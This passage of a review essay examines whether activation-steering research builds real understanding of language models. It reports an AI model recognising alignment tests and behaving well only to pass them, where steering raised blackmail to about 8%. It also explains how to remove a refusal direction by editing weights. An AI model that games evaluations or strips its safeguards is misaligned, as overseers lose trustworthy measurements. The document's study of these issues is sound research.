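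The researchers then followed the edits through Gemma's layers. Vectors for different concepts turned towards a common direction, and their cosine with it rose from about 0.2 at layer 28 to 0.75 at layer 41. A single linear formula with a constant term predicted the final change for new concepts with a cosine of 0.85. Predicting the common direction every time would already give about 0.75, so this is only limited evidence that the later layers treat edits in a simple way. Adding the predicted change directly at layer 41 gave a stronger result. The model then reported an edit with a probability of 0.503, compared with 0.502 after ordinary steering and 0.326 when the original vector was added at that layer.

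Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions and found that all five were easier to steer after being trained to notice steering. In Gemma, the success rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 32B's answers were incoherent, while the trained models still wrote fluently and more often gave the wrong answer they were steered towards. This fits the explanation by Xu's team that text breaks down when activations leave their normal region, since the training had exposed the models to such activations. Nobody had used that explanation to predict the result, which Fonseca Rivera and Africa call surprising.

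The training also cut Gemma's accuracy on the maths test GSM8K from 82.8% to 13.0%, and raised the share of harmful requests that the Qwen model complied with, without any steering, from 1% to 23%. Some of the extra susceptibility may therefore come from general damage from the fine-tuning rather than from learning to detect vectors. Training the same models for equally long on an unrelated task would help to separate the two causes.

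## 2024 to 2026: whether steering research adds up to understanding

Researchers can get better at steering every year without learning why it works. For interpretability, it matters what kind of knowledge they have gained and whether it will help with models nobody has steered yet.

### Recipes, regularities and explanations

Steering research can produce three kinds of knowledge. A recipe is a set of instructions, such as which examples to compare, which layers to try and how strong to make the edit. A regularity is a pattern that holds in many models. An explanation gives the reason for a pattern, which lets researchers predict results in untested cases.

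Steering research has produced many practical techniques. In a comment on the April 2024 post on refusal, Panickssery listed what the post added to earlier work. The team found that comparing harmful instructions with harmless ones gave a better vector than comparing responses. It also investigated which token position to read, and found that removing the direction at every layer worked better than steering at a single layer. She valued these details because she had tried to switch off refusal herself and knew how hard it was without the right technique.

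Existing steering recipes often don't determine what will work in a new case. For example, researchers have chosen layers spread over most of the model, even though the usual advice is to try the middle ones.

| What researchers steered | Model | Layers chosen | Depth in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love | GPT-2 XL | 6 of 48 | 13% |
| Seven behaviours, including refusal | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 13 of 32 | 41% |
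| Conspiracy theories | GPT-2 XL | 23 of 48 | 48% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16 of 28 | 57% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20 of 28 | 71% |
| Assistant axis | Llama, 80 layers | 56 to 71 of 80 | 70 to 89% |

These projects differ in model, behaviour and type of edit, so a good theory might explain the spread. Without one, anyone who wants to steer a new behaviour in a new model has to run another sweep.

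There are fewer regularities, but some are well supported. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in every one of their 13 models, and others have repeated the result. *Does a single direction mediate refusal?* (Leung, 2026) tested it on a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the model refuse fewer new harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse more harmless ones. Removing a random direction did not lower refusals of harmful requests. A difference in means also usually steers better than the direction a classifier learns. Li's team, Zou's team and AxBench all found this, on different models and tasks.

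Explanations are the scarcest kind of understanding. Researchers know that many chat models have a refusal direction, but cannot derive this from how the models learn. The models may have one only because companies train them on similar text and refusals, so a model trained differently might not. Arditi has also worked on finding the features from which a model computes its refusal. He wrote that the method did not give very interpretable features for prompts far from the border between refusing and complying.

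Techniques found by trial and error can be explained later. Turner's team subtracted an opposite prompt because it seemed to work better, and work on mean-centring later offered a reason for part of the benefit. If this happened often, such techniques would be a step towards a theory.

### How one project leads to the next

The best argument that steering research is cumulative is that later projects start from what earlier ones built. Turner's team used the cheese vector to find the channels that track cheese, and Cheng and colleagues used the refusal direction to find a circuit after a direct search had stalled. Preventative steering required a way to compute a vector for a trait.

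Researchers now also use steering to test other ideas about models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and his team, describes a project by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin on models trained to reason step by step. They compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from and found that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. Given the "Wait", the base model could continue reasonably well. Venhoff and Arcuschin therefore suspected that the base model could already backtrack but didn't start doing so at the right points.

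To test this, they let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. At those points, they added a steering vector that made the base model backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They only needed to know that this vector reliably caused backtracking, not why adding a vector works.

The same document gives a less tidy history of two methods than their papers do. Lu's team began its work on the assistant axis with the vague question "What is the Assistant?" and spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before finding the main direction. The work on concept ablation fine-tuning had a clear goal, which was to stop a model from learning an unwanted cue without changing the training data. But the researchers tried and dropped several methods, including one that removed unwanted directions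 from the training signal, before they settled on removing them from the activations.

Much of what researchers take from earlier projects is therefore working tools and a sense of what to try. Like the earlier methods, the newer ones depend on a model's later layers responding usefully to an edit in the middle, and no theory explains why they do. If a new kind of model did not respond this way, the methods would probably all fail, and researchers would have had little warning.

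### Steering in an alignment audit

AI companies have begun to use steering to assess their own models. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour, such as blackmail, and the rate of such behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

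This work also started with curiosity, when someone on the team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking that real people were using it. The steered model blackmailed more. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the method that Turner's team had published in 2023. Sparse autoencoders did not do better, although Nanda's team says that in 2024 it would have expected them to make this sort of steering easier. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda also used the case to argue for simple methods.

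The audit is good evidence that steering is useful, but weaker evidence that the field has learned much since 2023, because two years of refinements made little difference to the vector that worked best. Perhaps the first method happened to be very good.

The 8% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what the vector does. The true rate could be higher if the vector removed only part of the model's suspicion, or lower if the vector also contained something related to misbehaviour and so caused some of the blackmail itself. Nanda's team doubts that the vector caused blackmail in this way but thinks it is important to check. Many other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, so what the model writes about being tested doesn't reliably show whether the edit worked.

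Researchers can check such a method by building a case with a known answer. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (October 2025), Nanda and others trained an open model to behave differently when it believed it was being tested, then checked whether steering restored its ordinary behaviour. This kind of test can show that a method works on a difference that researchers trained into a model, but a difference that arises on its own in a larger model may take another form.

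A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked whether Anthropic could have done the opposite and steered the released model to think it was always in a test. That might have kept misbehaviour at 0% on Anthropic's tests. But it would work only as long as the model behaved well in tests and did not detect the steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa had shown that models can learn to detect it. To judge how long the method would keep working, someone would need to know why the vector works.

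### Does a working edit validate the theory behind it?

In the comments on the 2024 refusal post, a reader complained that a model that does what its users ask is not misaligned, so removing refusals had little to do with safety. Nanda, who had supervised the project, replied that it was mainly interpretability research. The team wanted to see whether insights about a model's internals could be useful on a real task, as "validation that our techniques and models of interpretability were correct". He tentatively thought the project had succeeded, though less than he would have liked.

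Another reader disagreed, arguing that the method did not usefully improve on existing ways of removing refusals, so its success did not reduce the chance that "your techniques are fake".

Part of the argument was about how useful the method was. The team had shown how to make directional ablation permanent by editing the model's weights. If W is a matrix whose output goes into the residual stream, and u is the refusal direction, the edited matrix is

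W′ = W − u(u·W)

where u·W is the list of dot products between u and each column of W. If u is (1, 0), for example, the edit sets the first row of W to zero, so the output can never extend along u. This takes no training. Nanda thought that it was cheaper than fine-tuning, but conceded that the team had not compared the two carefully and that the result might be a bit worse. The critic doubted that anyone who tried every method and kept the best would end up with this one. One of the post's authors pointed out that a researcher who had published work on removing safeguards by fine-tuning had chosen the new method for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. But Arditi had helped him, so this was not quite an independent choice.

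Lawrence Chan, who had worked on explaining how small networks learn arithmetic, replied that interpretability researchers easily fool themselves into thinking they have found something profound. They can guard against this by gathering strong evidence at every level of an explanation, which is very hard, or by doing something new and difficult on a real system. Chan did not think this project was better grounded than other steering work.

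Rohin Shah argued that a researcher who looks for anything interpretable in a model will find something, such as a feature for Arabic text. Arditi's team had instead started from one of the few behaviours that many people care about, and had still found something interesting. Shah thought this made it less likely that interpretability only works where it is easy. The critic agreed that this made the results slightly better.

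Nanda and his critic were partly arguing about different theories. A method can support a claim about how a model works without outperforming other methods. Suppose that removing one direction had an 80% chance of working if harmful requests share a signal for refusal, and a 10% chance if they depend on many unrelated signals. Success would then multiply the odds of a shared signal by eight, even if fine-tuning removes refusals more thoroughly.

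But Nanda had also spoken of validating the field's techniques and its general picture of models. The right way to test whether studying a model's internals gives practical advantages is to compare it with fine-tuning, which the team had not done. One success is also weak evidence that models represent most concepts as directions, since refusal might be an unusually simple case.

### The pragmatic position

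By December 2025 Nanda had moved closer to his critics. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, his team gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and thanked Shah for "being right about many of these points well before we were". The team argues that researchers should choose a problem that matters for making advanced AI safe, find a task that lets them measure progress with today's models, and try the simplest methods first.

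The team's main evidence was its own experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders could rebuild activations from a few directions. It came to think this had taught it little, because nobody knew how small the error had to be before an autoencoder became useful. It learned more from testing specific predictions. For example, it had expected classifiers built from a few autoencoder directions to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

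The opening statement in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) had already raised such doubts, judging that reverse-engineering was very far from being useful and failed to explain much of what models can do. The Google DeepMind team still thinks some researchers should attempt reverse-engineering, but wants everyone to judge the results by what they make possible.

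This standard leaves room for explanations. The team accepts a correct prediction as a sufficient test of understanding, and gives directional ablation as one example. It does not classify the audit of Sonnet 4.5 as interpretability, because the researchers used the model's internals to control the model, not to understand it. The practical success that the team admires most is therefore, by its own account, not direct evidence that steering leads to understanding.

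Several replies concerned what happens when researchers pursue a score. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* endorses the change of direction but warns that the harder researchers optimise a stand-in task, the less it may reflect the real goal. The Sonnet audit shows how this could happen. Lindsey's team needed to find a vector that removed the model's suspicion of being tested, and only then look at the blackmail rate. If the team had simply kept the vector that raised the blackmail rate most, it might have chosen one that makes models malicious. According to Nanda's team, Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research.

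In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric. Yogesh thinks it is a mistake to compromise by using interpretability tools but judging them by a metric, because researchers will then keep whatever beats the baseline, whether or not they learn anything from it. This is a real danger for steering. A researcher who cared only about the score would have stopped using classifiers as steering vectors without asking why such good detectors steer badly.

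Yet the choice is less stark than Yogesh suggests, because trying to improve a metric can lead to understanding if researchers ask why a method did badly. Arditi's team had a practical aim, and when subtraction didn't achieve it, they found a likely reason in the geometry of the activations.

### The ambitious position

Four days after Nanda's team published its case, Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defended the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion, compares understanding a network to using a proper debugger on a program. A programmer who only prints a few values has to guess at the fault, while a debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once.

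His second argument, which applies directly to steering, is that advanced AI will probably look very different from current models, so people need knowledge that will outlast those models. Choosing a layer and a coefficient by a sweep is similar to repairing a program by switching settings until it works, because neither shows when the fix will fail. Someone who knew why a steering edit worked could say which changes to a model would make it fail, or at least see the failure coming.

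Gao uses an example to answer the charge that reverse-engineering lacks clear measures of progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Their circuit contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, and left out the MLP layers. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it does so in models it trained from scratch to have few connections, so the comparison favours the new method. He also concedes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of an explanation.

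One reader replied that full understanding is impossible even in principle, because the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no person can keep it all in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require ruling out every hidden structure elsewhere in the network that might change the answer. The reader saw no reason to call the goal ambitious if it is only to give more reliable answers than before.

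Another reader defended Gao by arguing that simpler tools have a limit. If developers find a warning sign inside a model and train against it, the model may learn to hide the sign instead of changing its behaviour. The reader thought developers who understood the cause of the behaviour would have a better chance of removing it. Steering research has a similar example, in which Grant and colleagues deleted the part of the training signal that lay along the evil direction and their model became evil by other routes.

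Richard Ngo objected to the pragmatic position for a different reason. In a comment on the Google DeepMind post, he argued that researchers can almost never predict what an important breakthrough will be useful for, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. He wanted more research that, if successful, would let people know in advance that a system is safe. Shah replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from small practical steps, and that such steps can greatly reduce the risk from AI without a deep theory of intelligence.

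The origin of activation steering partly supports both of them. The method came from curiosity about a network that moved a mouse through a maze to find cheese, not from an attempt to build a tool for auditing chatbots. Nanda's team now advises researchers to hold projects on toy models to a higher standard, and might have questioned whether this one was relevant to advanced AI. But the team's advice to drop an exploratory project that shows no promise after about two weeks would not have stopped Turner, because the cheese vector was the first edit he tried.

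### Lenses, steam engines and alchemy

People were already arguing about theory and practice in machine learning in 2017, when Ali Rahimi said in a talk about work with Ben Recht that the field had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had advanced metallurgy, dyeing and glassmaking, but added that they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as lenses came before optics and steam engines before thermodynamics.

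LeCun was right that the telescope and the steam engine came before the theories that explained them, but theory can also lead to new designs and show which ones can't work. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) tells the story of Venetian glassmakers who ground lenses for spectacles. Galileo heard of the Dutch spyglass in 1609 and, through skilled lens work, improved its magnification from about three times to twenty. Two years later Johannes Kepler explained how the instrument forms an image and used his explanation to design a different telescope with a wider field of view. Steam engines had been in use for over a century when Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that no engine can exceed an efficiency set by the temperatures it runs between.

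By that standard, theories of steering have begun to do what Kepler's did. Singh and colleagues' spread-matching edit and Ye and colleagues' tail subtraction both began with a theoretical argument. Steering doesn't yet have an equivalent of Carnot's limit, from which a researcher could work out before any experiment how much a given vector can change a given model. The history of science doesn't show how long that should take, since Kepler needed two years and the theory of the steam engine took more than a hundred.

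Bau tells the story to argue for curiosity, because Galileo had no practical reason to point his telescope at the sky. A reader objected that Galileo had long been working on the major scientific questions of his day and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and added a passage on Copernicus. In the corrected version, the telescope came from craft, and a theoretical dispute gave Galileo a reason to point it at the planets. Shard theory played a similar role in the maze project.

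Trial and error can be systematic. The historian Friedrich Steinle calls an experiment exploratory when researchers who lack a trusted theory vary the conditions one at a time and look for stable rules. In the 1730s Charles Dufay electrified as many materials as he could and concluded that there are two kinds of electricity. A sweep over layers also varies one condition at a time, but researchers usually run it to find the best setting, and many report little beyond that setting. If they published every result for many behaviours and models, others could look for rules in the failures too.

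A further objection is that AI is engineering and should follow results without worrying much about analysis. Christopher Potts considers this in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, along with the view that networks are too complicated to explain. He points out that biologists are not deterred by the complexity of living things, and that people designed neural networks but did not design cells. This comparison is a little too encouraging, because engineers design a network's layers and training but not what it learns. Still, researchers can record every activation and repeat an experiment exactly, which few biologists can do.

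### What each side should expect to see by now

If the pragmatic position is right, simple tools should already have solved some problems on leading models that other methods could not. The Sonnet 4.5 audit is at least close to such a case. The obvious alternative to steering was to write more realistic tests, but this is difficult because the model can recognise text written by a language model. Telling the model that it is not in a test would not help much either, since it has no reason to treat that as true. Steering may have its clearest advantage where people cannot rely on a model to accept what they tell it. Prompting did far better than steering in AxBench, where the model had no reason to resist.

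Defenders of the ambitious position should expect explanations to become stricter and to spread from small models to larger ones. Gao hopes for a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1 (2018), and thinks studying it would show researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2. Nobody has built the GPT-1-scale model yet, and he gives no date by which its absence should count against his position, so the position is hard to test for now.

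For the most part, each new model still needs a new sweep, and the methods of 2023 remain hard to beat. Someone who doubts that steering research accumulates at all would expect this. But it is also consistent with the view that the research accumulates recipes, because a sweep that takes little compute and reliably finds a good setting may be all that a practical researcher needs.

A forecasting test could separate these views. Before anyone steers a new model, researchers would write down which layer and strength they expect to work best for each behaviour, and which behaviours they expect to resist steering. Then they would run the full sweep. Researchers who know only recipes and regularities should be able to forecast well for a model that resembles earlier ones, but forecasting well for a model with a different design or kind of training would require some grasp of why steering works.
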